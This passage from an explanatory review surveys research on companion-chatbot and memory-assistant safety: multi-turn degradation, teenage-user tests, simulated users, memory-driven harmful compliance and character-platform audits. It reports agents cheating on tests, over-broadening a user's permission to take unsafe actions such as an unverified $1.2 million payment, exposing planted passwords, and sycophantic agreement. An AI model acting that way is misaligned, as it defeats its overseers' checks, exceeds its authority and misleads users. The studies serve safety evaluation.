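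This doesn't necessarily contradict CompanionEval. A conversation that goes from mildly worrying to dangerous raises the average score at each step, but CompanionEval would record a single failure. The simulated users also planned their messages to draw out failures, so their own escalation could explain part of the rise.

To separate the causes, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first response in a conversation that scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale and replaced it with a safer one. They then continued both versions with the same chatbot. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's responses scored about 0.4 points lower in the version with the safer reply, and the difference didn't noticeably fade. The effect is small, but it is direct evidence that a chatbot's own bad reply makes its later ones worse, which the repeated-chances formula doesn't account for.

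A product could try to interrupt the process by reminding the model of the facts at intervals. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, compared this periodic "grounding" with a single safety instruction and with no intervention. It simulated nine users under each condition, for 27 conversations of 12 turns each. On a scale from −1 to 4 for endorsing unsupported beliefs, periodic grounding scored 0.55 points lower than no intervention. It did no better than the single instruction, which would be simpler to add. Because the pilot relied on nine synthetic users and automated judges, it supports running a larger trial but is not enough to base a product decision on.

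### Whether the ranking and the kinds of failure change

CompanionEval ranks the models in mostly the same order in its one-turn and seven-turn tests. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.88, and in 39 of the 45 possible pairs, the same model is safer at both lengths. Cisco found that the order changed much more between its single-turn and multi-turn tests, but it used different attacks in each. CompanionEval used the same settings, simulated user and judge throughout, so the larger changes in Cisco's results may be due more to the different attacks than to conversation length.

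MiniMax-M3 is the main exception. It came second on the one-turn test, statistically tied with the three models just behind it. At seven turns it failed in 18.45% of dialogues, while each of those three failed in less than 10%. A company choosing among the four could not have seen this difference from the one-turn test.

Even the one-turn test included a character and a user trying to make the model fail. A high correlation between two companion tests doesn't establish that a ranking from an ordinary benchmark would hold on either of them.

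The researchers treat disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity as harms specific to companion relationships. The five safest models failed in these four categories 9.54% of the time on average, compared with 6.37% for the other nine. They conclude that a model can be safe in general and still be unsafe as a companion.

Nearly all of that gap comes from infidelity, which covers a companion expressing love for someone else or implying a sexual relationship with them. The five models' failure rates averaged 18.6% on infidelity and about 6.5% on the other three relationship categories, almost the same as on the general categories. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of the time on infidelity, and these failures made up more than half of its total. How much this matters depends on the product, since a jealous storyline could be entertaining in an interactive romance but distressing to a user who regards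 the companion as a partner.

General-purpose safety filters may do little against disregard, control, manipulation or infidelity. The researchers gave their definitions of these harms to two such filters, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and tested the filters on CompanionEval dialogues. Neither correctly identified a single case of any of the four harms.

### Teenagers who push back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test that varies how the user reacts to the chatbot. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, which the team expanded into 983 variants. When the chatbot offers help or refuses a request, the test software copies the conversation at that point and continues each copy with a different user reply. For example, the simulated teenager might accept a refusal in one copy and keep asking with emotional pressure in another. The conversations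 last up to 20 exchanges.

The team tested 18 chatbot configurations, with and without a system prompt written for teenagers. The prompt gave the user's age range and instructions to put safety first, avoid romance and emotional dependence, and encourage support from trusted people. A judge scored each conversation on whichever of 22 safety criteria applied. The table shows the failure rates, pooled across chatbots.

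| Area | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, self-harm and other acute dangers | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Medical and therapeutic limits | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Emotional dependence and romance | 51.8% | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

The prompt worked best against behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A company can apparently stop a chatbot from declaring love more easily than it can get the chatbot to recognise indirect signs that a teenager is at risk of suicide.

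These rates overstate the chance of a failure in any one conversation. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine variants. When they calculated a separate rate for each of the teenager's replies, chatbots without the added prompt failed 19.9% of the time when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

Pushing back against a refusal had a larger effect on some criteria. Without the prompt, pushback raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental health diagnoses and 9.7 for medication advice. With the prompt, the increases were 4.0, 9.9 and 7.7 points, so the prompt gave little protection against a teenager who kept asking for a diagnosis.

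In one conversation, a simulated 14-year-old who had talked to a chatbot every night for ten months asked GPT-5.6 Luna to say "I love you". Luna refused twice, then agreed to say the words in a role-play clearly labelled as pretence. In the tenth exchange, after several more requests, it said them without the label. A test that ended after five exchanges would have recorded only careful refusals. Luna was the safest companion in CompanionEval, with a seven-turn failure rate of 5.39%.

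Some of the chatbots save the reasoning they produce before replying, so the team could check whether it identified a risk. When the reasoning missed the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't plan every step the criterion required, 58% failed. When it included a full plan, 14% failed. Obvious risks may also be easier to handle, so better planning wouldn't necessarily produce the whole improvement.

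The prompt changed the ranking of the chatbots only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 between overall failure rates with and without it. Its effect on a single kind of harm could be much larger. Muse Spark 1.3 at its lowest reasoning setting had the highest failure rate on emotional dependence and romance, 70.2%, and the prompt cut this to 8.9%. Without the prompt, no chatbot had a failure rate below 19.1% in that area, so adding the prompt to this model reduced failures more than switching to any other chatbot without it would have.

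### Judges who know the user

A judge who sees only a conversation can miss a danger that comes from the user's circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects scores. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, rated each response from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which described users with low, medium or high vulnerability.

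For highly vulnerable users, the rating of the same responses dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly. The models hadn't seen the user profiles in this experiment, so they could hardly have tailored their advice. The lower ratings therefore measure the risk to the user rather than a failure by the model to use information it had.

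In a second experiment, the user mentioned one, three or five personal facts when asking the question. With five facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating the judge gave without seeing the profile. The result was similar whether the facts were the ones professionals considered most relevant or the ones people said they would be most likely to mention, though the two lists largely overlapped.

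No experts checked the judge's ratings, which is a serious weakness. The judge is a model, and it might lower its rating when told that someone is ill and in debt, whatever the advice. Researchers could test this by showing it advice that a professional had written for that particular person. If the rating still fell, the judge would be reacting to the profile alone. Kempermann and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and place more weight on the direction of the effect than on its size.

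Knowing the user's circumstances doesn't guarantee a safe response either. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models a user's medical condition or criminal record along with a request that would be harmless from most people. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of the requests that were risky for that user. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. These models are now old, and the test counts refusal as the only safe response, so a model that answered a question about alcohol from someone with a drinking problem would fail even if it answered with care.

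The user's vulnerability can also affect how models compare. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like the other chatbots with simulated users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far worse with those who had mania. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, and still did when the researchers used GPT-5 instead of Claude models as the simulated user and judge. The chatbots gave less concerning responses to healthy simulated users than to vulnerable ones with the same six aims. A company that tested with users much healthier than its own would therefore get a misleading failure rate, and perhaps a misleading ranking.

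### How well simulated users stand in for people

Clinicians who read these conversations generally find them plausible. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians rated the exchanges 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. For *SAFE-Teen*, four clinicians but no teenagers checked the messages of the model that played the teenager. The clinicians rated it "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the rest.

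However, plausibility is a weak standard. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, notes that nobody has established what simulated conversations should resemble. Clinicians may compare them with therapy sessions, but people are usually more direct with chatbots than in therapy. Simulated users could also reproduce stereotypes of the people they represent.

A simulated user may also fail to behave as instructed. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that clinicians checked the same test. The simulated users usually conveyed their assigned level of suicide risk, but they disclosed it exactly as openly as instructed in only a minority of cases. Most mismatches were off by one category. Even so, a test of whether chatbots notice hints may contain fewer hints than its designers intended.

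The best comparisons of simulated users with real people come from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators deal with the same customer service agent. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, success rate and feedback matched those of the people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulated customers were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change approach quietly, while real customers were more likely to object. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers.

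Averages can hide such differences. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) sorted 18 shopping tasks by how often an agent completed them with simulated users. The agent's average success rate was 50% with simulated users, by design, and 45.2% with Americans. But with real users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Some of this could be luck, since the sorting relied on five runs per task. The simulation's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

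*SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concluded that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective and cheap substitute for people when testing assistants. But *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. A simulator might be good enough to compare two assistants but still give the wrong failure rate for both.

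Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, found a gap of this kind. They showed models part of an AI's answer, had them choose between relying on it and looking the answer up, and compared their choices with people's choices in an earlier study. One model ranked 15 conditions in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its reliance rates differed from theirs by an average of 30.9 percentage points. The ranking is also less impressive given that a simple rule based only on how confident the answer sounded, fitted to the human results, achieved 0.94. The study tested single decisions rather than conversations.

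Errors in simulating users could bias safety tests in either direction. A simulated user who explains a problem clearly makes a danger easier to notice than a real user who mentions it in passing, so the chatbot looks safer than it is. Instructing simulated users to press for a failure makes it look less safe. CompanionEval's simulated users may do both, and its seven-turn average of 28.14% could be too high for typical users and too low for some vulnerable ones. Testing live apps with simulated users, as some auditors do, would make the product realistic but would not correct these errors.

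*CompanionSafe* includes one check against real conversations. The researchers trained a filter called CompanionGuard on the failures from their simulated dialogues, then tested it on new simulated dialogues and two collections of real companion chats. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a filter catches most unsafe responses and raises few false alarms. CompanionGuard scored 77.46 on the simulated dialogues but 59.32 and 41.96 on the real chats. The collections differ in how they define harm and how much of it they contain, which affects F1, so the drop isn't solely due to the difference between simulated and real chats. CompanionGuard still scored higher on both real collections than the general-purpose filter it was built from when both had the same definitions of harm. The simulated failures therefore resembled real ones in some ways, but a company that relied on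 the simulated score would have overestimated how well the filter worked on real chats.

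## Experiments with assistants that remember earlier sessions

Kempermann and colleagues put the user's circumstances in the question. An assistant with memory adds them without being asked, using notes from earlier sessions that the user may have forgotten. Such notes can make responses safer, and OpenAI stores safety summaries for this purpose. But ordinary notes about work, hobbies and family can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, and memory causes other failures when the user asks for nothing harmful.

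### Harmful requests with harmless memories

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced PS-Bench, which sends the same harmful requests to a model with and without memory. Ten invented users had chat histories about everyday matters such as routines, hobbies and plans. Five memory systems stored notes from these histories. When a harmful request arrived, the system added three retrieved memories to the prompt. The baseline without memory used the same prompt, including its instruction to use a natural, spoken tone, but with everything about the user removed.

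The 750 requests came mostly from existing safety benchmarks and covered eight categories of harm. The table shows the ASR, with each response counted as one attempt. Each figure is an average over the categories and, where there was memory, over the ten users.

| Model | No memory | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LDAgent | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.63% | 13.95% | 22.23% | 18.53% | 15.28% | 20.55% |
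| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00% | 21.41% | 28.61% | 26.23% | 30.93% | 28.65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.75% | 19.89% | 20.88% | 23.18% | 23.00% | 24.91% |
| GPT-4o | 14.50% | 27.08% | 24.51% | 28.08% | 28.55% | 29.33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.13% | 26.79% | 29.66% | 28.73% | 28.05% | 28.46% |

Memory raised the ASR in all 25 combinations. The paper's headline range, an increase of 15.8% to 243.7%, is relative to the ASR without memory. The smallest increase is GPT-4o-mini's rise from 23.13% to 26.79% with Mem0, or 3.66 percentage points. The largest is DeepSeek-V3.2's rise from 9.00% to 30.93% with LDAgent, or 21.93 points. Relative increases are a poor guide to which product is safer. With Mem0, Qwen3-8B's ASR rose by 61.6%, about four times GPT-4o-mini's relative increase, but was still only about half as high as GPT-4o-mini's.

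DeepSeek-V3.2 was the second safest of the five models without memory but the least safe with LDAgent, and it came third or fourth with the other four memory systems. Guo and colleagues ran the requests only once without memory, so its 9.00% has a margin of error of about 2 points, which makes its second place a tie with the two Qwen models. Its 14-point lead over GPT-4o-mini was far too large to be chance, but the lead shrank to 5.4 points with Mem0, and with LDAgent DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.9 points worse. A company that had preferred it to GPT-4o-mini for its single-turn score would have gained little after switching memory on. Choosing Qwen3-8B, the safest model without memory, would still have given the company the safest model with four of the five systems.

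The models differed even more on self-harm requests, which matter particularly in a companion app. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 1% of these requests without memory and on 20.4% to 39.8% with it. GPT-4o-mini's failure rate rose from 16% without memory to between 16.6% and 21.8% with it.

The ASR generally rose when the assistant had more information about the user. With LDAgent, GPT-4o-mini's ASR was 25.05% with one retrieved memory, 28.05% with three and 31.18% with ten. Adding a description of the user's personality to the three memories raised it to 33.64%. With MemOS, the same addition raised the overall ASR from 28.73% to 35.38% and the ASR for self-harm from 21.8% to 33.0%. A companion app is likely to keep this kind of profile.

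These rates are not predictions for a product. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and every test used the same personal-assistant prompt, so a different prompt could change both the baseline and the effect of memory. Some of the requests are also mild, such as one in the abuse category that only offers an opinion about eating dead pets. The judge seems reliable, since it agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of 160 responses.

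### Why a true memory might lower a model's guard

Guo and colleagues attribute the increase to "intent legitimation", in which a true and harmless memory makes a harmful request look justified. In their example, a user named Audrey mentions that she is planning a forest hike with her dog, then asks for a tutorial on starting a fire and making it spread quickly. The assistant refuses when it has no memory, but when it remembers the hike, it treats the request as being about a campfire and explains how to build one. With A-Mem, Audrey's memories raised the ASR on the AdvBench requests from 1.4% to 5.8%.

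The assistant's guess has some basis, because someone planning a hike is more likely than a stranger to want a campfire. A judge who knew the user, like the one in *Safe for Whom?*, might therefore be more lenient than PS-Bench's judge, which looks for harmful content regardless of the user's history. But a fire that spreads quickly is dangerous in a forest, so the memory of the hike was also a reason for more caution.

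If intent legitimation is the cause, memories on the same subject as the request should raise the ASR the most. To test this, the researchers added sessions on a single theme, such as depression or money trouble, to the histories of two users per theme. They report that the ASR rose mainly in the categories that matched the theme. However, they measured the rise from the stateless baseline, so it includes the effect of each user's other memories.

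Compared with ordinary memory, the themed histories changed the average across the seven non-privacy categories by only −0.7 to +1.4 points, depending on the model and memory system. Privacy failures often rose more, apparently because these runs also stored details such as addresses. The explanation could still be right, because a theme given to two out of ten users could affect them strongly and barely move the average. Comparing those two users before and after the theme was added would be a better test.

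The second piece of evidence is from Qwen3-8B's activations. Guo and colleagues found the direction that best separated activations for known harmful requests from those for harmless ones. PS-Bench requests without memory were near the harmful end, and adding memories moved them towards the harmless end. Intent legitimation would produce this shift, but so might any harmless text added to a harmful request, and the comparison has no control with unrelated text of the same length. Unlike Lu and colleagues, who used activation capping, Guo and colleagues also didn't alter the activations to test whether the shift causes harmful answers.

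Their third argument is that a fix aimed at intent legitimation works. Before the model answers, a separate step picks out memories that might excuse the request and writes a reminder not to treat them as an excuse. With GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the ASR from 28.73% to 19.63% with MemOS, from 28.46% to 19.40% with MemU and from 29.66% to 24.14% with A-Mem. The model's ability to answer questions from memory hardly changed with MemOS and MemU but fell substantially with A-Mem.

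The first two results are below the 23.13% that GPT-4o-mini scored with no memory, so the reminder must do more than cancel the effect of memory. It also tells the model to refuse harmful requests in general, so it probably works partly as an ordinary safety instruction. Giving the stateless model the same instruction would show how much of the improvement is related to memory. So far, there is much stronger evidence that ASR increases than there is for why it does.

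The size of the effect also varied between users. In a harder version of the test, another model wrote requests to suit each user's life and hid a harmful aim behind a reasonable-looking purpose. Adding MemOS to Qwen3-235B raised the ASR from 15.8% to 40.8% for Deborah, a bereaved user who relied on the assistant emotionally, and from 6.6% to 15.9% for Evan, whose history was mostly routine. Guo and colleagues conclude that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk. But each user had a different set of requests, Deborah's rate was already more than twice Evan's without memory, and the relative increases were similar, at 158% and 142%.

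### Memories that accumulate over months

A companion's memory grows for as long as the user keeps the app, so a test result may not hold months later. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with office assistants that answer emails and handle appointments. Counting failures over time would have been a misleading way to measure the effect of memory. When an assistant processed 1,867 emails from an Enron employee, failures accumulated both with and without memory, and the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

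The researchers therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 harmless messages. They also gave these messages to an assistant with an empty memory. They counted a failure as memory-induced only if the response was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In one case, the memory system had summarised two employees' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

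Failures generally became more common as the memory grew. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, memory-induced failure rates reached roughly 30% to 50% for systems that searched their whole history, but stayed at about 10% to 20% for a system that kept only recent messages. On the Enron emails, the rates were about 5% to 15%. Shuffling the stored interactions preserved most of the upward trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

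All these figures are higher than an ordinary user should expect. The researchers chose test messages on which at least one memory system had already failed, though a random set showed the same trend at lower rates. The judge also raised many false alarms. A person checked 855 pairs of responses and confirmed only 81 of the 161 that the judge had labelled as memory-induced failures.

The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe responses written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. As a result, it overstated the effect of memory. With memory, the share of unsafe responses in this sample rose from 13.3% to 33.6% by the judge's count and from 9.7% to 20.7% by the human count. Memory still doubled the failure rate by the human count, but almost half of the percentage-point increase that the judge reported came from its own errors.

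Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't depend on how much is in memory and so can't have produced the upward trend. But some errors may depend on it, because the judge sometimes mistook a person's own details for someone else's, and an assistant with a larger memory has more such details to repeat. Checking the judge's accuracy at each memory size would show whether its errors vary with memory.

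The results also apply only partly to companion apps. An office assistant stores information about many people and can give one person's details to another, whereas a companion's memory usually belongs to one user. For companions, outdated information is a more likely problem. In one Enron test, the assistant used an old postcode from memory even though the current email thread had corrected it. A companion could similarly treat a former partner as a current one.

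A possible safeguard is to check retrieved memories before the model responds. The researchers' monitor caught 97% of the failures caused by memory in the medical practice and 98.4% in the university office. Its overall accuracy scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false, so a product that dropped memories at every warning would lose many useful ones.

### Failures without a harmful request

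*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two failures that can follow an innocent question. In cross-domain leakage, the assistant brings a memory into a conversation where it doesn't belong. For instance, a user asking for help with a job application might get a response shaped by a memory of an old romance. In memory-induced sycophancy, the assistant agrees with a user's belief stored in its memory when the question calls for an objective answer.

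Most safety benchmarks would miss either failure, because neither requires a harmful request or dangerous information. A model with a perfect AILuminate score could still call a user's bad investment plan sound because its notes described the user as a gifted investor.

The benchmark has 200 cases of each failure and 100 in which the assistant should use its memory. Each case puts four to 16 memories into the system prompt. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53% for misplaced memories and 97% for sycophancy. The table shows five of the models.

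| Model | Misplaced memory | Sycophancy | Useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.0% | 99.5% | 19.0% |

The two medians greatly overstate how often these failures would happen in ordinary use. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the most effective ones. They also generated three responses per case and counted the case as a failure if any of them was bad. With a single response, the medians fall to about 28% for misplaced memories and 87% for sycophancy. The judge's verdicts were correct in nearly 80% of the cases that a person checked.

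Two controls show that memory causes much of the failure. With memory switched off, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average. In a separate test on 50 cases of each kind, the researchers swapped memories between cases, so that each question came with another user's notes. Sycophancy fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%, and misplaced memories fell from 4–59.5% to 2–20%. Because the prompts still contained memories, the extra text alone can't explain the original rates. The same control would improve PS-Bench.

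A model that answers fewer harmful requests than another may still be more likely to use memories where they don't belong. In PS-Bench, GPT-4o answered more harmful requests than Qwen3-235B with every memory system. In PersistBench, GPT-4o used memories where they didn't belong in 13% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 76%, though the two studies may have used different versions of the Qwen model. But GPT-4o also failed to use a relevant memory in more than half the cases where it should have.

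Developers face the same trade-off when they choose which memories the model sees. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving the model only memories whose embeddings closely matched the question. At the strictest setting, misplaced memories fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the model missed useful memories 97% of the time instead of 20%. Having another model choose the memories cut misplaced memories from 50% to 31% but hardly affected sycophancy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) proposes dividing the memories by subject and using only the relevant group, whereas many products insert them as one flat list.

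When 150 of the questions were asked at the end of short conversations, the failure rates stayed close to those in the single-turn test. Memory and conversation history don't seem to interact strongly for these failures, at least over a few turns. The standards would need adjusting for a companion app, however. People expect a companion to bring up their lives, so a remark that counts as misplaced in an assistant could be welcome there. Agreeing with a user's false beliefs would be harmful in both.

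Sycophancy also appears in tests not designed around memory. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell a model about a painful event, such as losing a pet, and ask for kindness. The model then wrote its own note about the conversation. In a new session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions with the note, compared with 22.0% without it.

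Notes from users who had suffered from careless praise had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 1% of sound arguments without such a note and 60% with one. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, did so for 53.9%. A test that measured only flattery would have missed this failure too.

### Memories that are wrong or one-sided

The memories in PS-Bench were true, whereas Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, gave nine models a mixture of correct and misleading memories, such as a personal story about coffee curing a headache with no mention of medical risks. The models then answered 108 questions, each with two related follow-ups, on subjects including health, money and privacy. After each round, the software stored the model's response as a new memory.

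On average, the models gave unsafe advice in 76.2% of first-round responses and 75.2% of third-round responses, so storing their own mistakes didn't make them steadily worse. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice, and the models kept this feedback in memory, the third-round average was 85.5%. GPT-5 had started 17 points ahead of the next safest model, but its unsafe rate rose from 49% to 78% and it lost its lead. A companion app that learns from its users' approval could become less safe in the same way if they reward it for agreeing with them.

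Xie and colleagues tested three of the models on the same questions without memory. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice 27.3% of the time without memory and 67.0% with it. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 50.5% and 85.2%. The rates without memory are also high because the researchers worded the questions persuasively.

Safety instructions, a web search and a tool for correcting memories together reduced Gemini's rate from 67.0% to 19.0%. As with the PS-Bench fix, the reduced rate is lower than the rate without memory, so the search or the instructions must have helped in some way other than repairing the memories.

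Attackers can also plant harmful content in an assistant's memory to influence later sessions, but *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) notes that existing research doesn't establish how common this is in deployed systems.

### Assistants that can act

PS-Bench and PersistBench apply to chat assistants. Although the PS-Bench paper calls its systems agents, they have no tools and can only write replies. The evidence on how memory affects assistants that can also act is mixed.

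MemEvoBench includes 83 tasks in which the model uses tools such as email and is given memories of earlier tasks that contain unsafe steps. Qwen3-32B failed on 77.1% of first-round tasks with these memories and 78.3% with no memory. A second model also did about equally badly with and without the memories. The high failure rates on these tasks are therefore not evidence that memory caused the failures. The tasks may have been so difficult that memory had little room to make the results worse.

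Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a clearer effect in agents that work on a user's computer. They planted fake passwords in the agent's files and gave it 20 routine programming tasks, along with one of its own earlier notes describing an unsafe way to do the task. They then added up to 20,000 tokens (units of text, often parts of words) of harmless, unrelated history. In all seven combinations of model and software tested, the agents exposed more passwords as the history grew. A program searched the output for the passwords, so no judge was needed.

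The combinations included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are much newer than the models in PS-Bench. GPT-5.4's failure rate reached 10% on one agent platform and 30% on another. With only 20 tasks, those rates amount to two and six failures, so the difference between platforms could be due to chance.

Liang and colleagues found the largest effects when they tested agents that turn a one-off permission into a rule. During a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote a note about this for later sessions. The researchers then gave it simulated tasks with much higher stakes, in which it should have checked with the user or run a safety check before acting. In one example, an agent with such a note sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

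Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in less than 1% of these tests. With notes, the rates were 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. Permission given during coding tasks affected everyday tasks as much as coding ones.

Much of the problem arose when the agents wrote the notes. In 93% of 599 notes, they recorded a broader permission than the user had given. Unsafe actions were usually less common, at 10% to 60%, when the agents received the original conversation instead of a note. That conversation showed that the permission was for a minor chore, but the agents often applied it too widely.

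The test software gave the agent its note at the start of every session. A product that searches its memory might not retrieve a note about deleting files when the user asks for a payment, so its failure rate could be lower. A product that always loads a short user profile would more closely match the experiment.

Newer models were not consistently safer. In another test, agents wrote notes while legitimately correcting outdated software tests, then worked on tasks they could pass only by cheating. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5. Yet Fable 5 had wrongly found flaws in more than half of sound arguments after reading a different kind of note. A company can't tell from one memory test how a model will handle other kinds of notes. It also needs to test with notes written by its own memory system, because testing with the original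 conversations instead could make the product look much safer than it is.

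## Audits of products on the market

Most of the experiments described so far started with a bare model and added a persona, a conversation history or a memory. Auditors instead open an account on a finished app and test it as a customer. Their results cover everything the company has put around the model, including hidden instructions, filters and parental alerts, so they can reveal faults that a test of the model alone would miss. But auditors usually can't tell which model an app runs, or switch off one part to see what changes. The company may also have updated the app by the time the auditors publish their results.

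### Sixteen character platforms

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) tested 16 platforms where users create and share AI characters, including Character.AI, which has over 100 million visits a month. The study used 5,000 harmful questions from SALAD-Bench, a single-turn benchmark with 16 categories of harm. It tested 100 popular characters on each platform and 100 others chosen at random from the default listing. Each character received 50 questions, so each group of 100 covered the full set.

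On average, 65.1% of the platforms' responses were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The platforms' rates ranged from just under 39% for LoveScape to 80% for Joyland, while every general model had a rate below 25%. The 41-point difference between the best and worst platforms is almost as large as the 47-point gap between the platform and general-model averages.

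The gap between the general models and the platforms was much wider for some categories of harm than for others. The general models almost never failed on questions about stereotypes or false beliefs, but the median platform failed on about 60% of them. A company that saw a near-perfect score for bias in a model's published results might not think to test for it again after adding characters. Characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content under the platforms' own rules failed on an average of 46% of the questions in that category.

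Characters on the same platform differed by more than chance would explain. Villains and members of criminal groups had unsafe rates more than 15 percentage points above their platform's average. Cruel characters were about 13 points above it, and humble or optimistic ones about 10 points below. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that users want some of this from fiction, since villains are expected to say nasty things. They are more concerned that criminal characters also gave advice on real crimes.

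On 13 of the 16 platforms, the popular characters were less safe than the random ones, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The largest differences were about 10 points. Testing random characters would therefore tend to understate the failure rate most users encounter.

Wei and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the less safe characters from features such as occupation, personality and popularity. It achieved an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1, which suggests that a platform could use character profiles to decide which characters to test first. However, they left out characters with middling scores, so the classifier would probably do worse on a full catalogue. Each character's score also comes from only 50 questions, so a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

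### What the gap can and can't tell a buyer

The platforms run different models and often don't disclose which. Some fine-tune their models for role-play, which lowered refusal rates in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Some let users choose the model. Less safe underlying models may therefore explain part of the 47-point gap. Giving the ten general models the same character descriptions would show how much of the gap a character prompt can produce.

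The platforms also had an extra chance to fail. The researchers asked each character every question twice in a row, because some platforms cut answers short and some characters open with a fixed reply. They then combined the two answers before judging them. The paper says the general models were tested the same way, but it describes only one prompt and one response per question for them.

If the general models answered only once, the comparison is unfair, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. If each of a character's two answers had the same, independent chance of being unsafe, a combined rate of 65.1% would require a single-answer rate of at least 41%, which is still more than twice the general models' rate. The single-answer rate could be lower if repeating the question made the characters more likely to answer unsafely.

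The judge's errors don't explain the gap either. On 500 answers that the researchers labelled themselves, the judge flagged 88.4% of the unsafe ones. Its other accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 19% of the safe ones. Correcting the platforms' rate for both errors gives about 67%, close to the published figure. The same correction doesn't work for the general models, because a judge with those error rates would rate at least 19% of answers unsafe, and it rated only 17.7% of theirs unsafe. Either it wrongly flagged a smaller share of those models' safe answers, or the 19% is too high. Measuring the judge's accuracy separately for platforms and general models would have settled this.

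The paper's refusal rates are less reliable. Wei and colleagues report that refusals made up a smaller share of the platforms' safe answers than of the general models'. However, they identified most refusals from a list of phrases such as "As an AI" and "I cannot", and a character who declines in its own voice might use none of them.

Each question was asked in a new chat, so the study provides no evidence about long conversations or memory. It does show that many characters fail even the simplest kind of test. A company that licenses a model with a good single-turn score could repeat that test inside its own app at little cost. A much higher failure rate there would be a warning before the company paid for longer tests.

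### Replika and Character.AI in longer conversations

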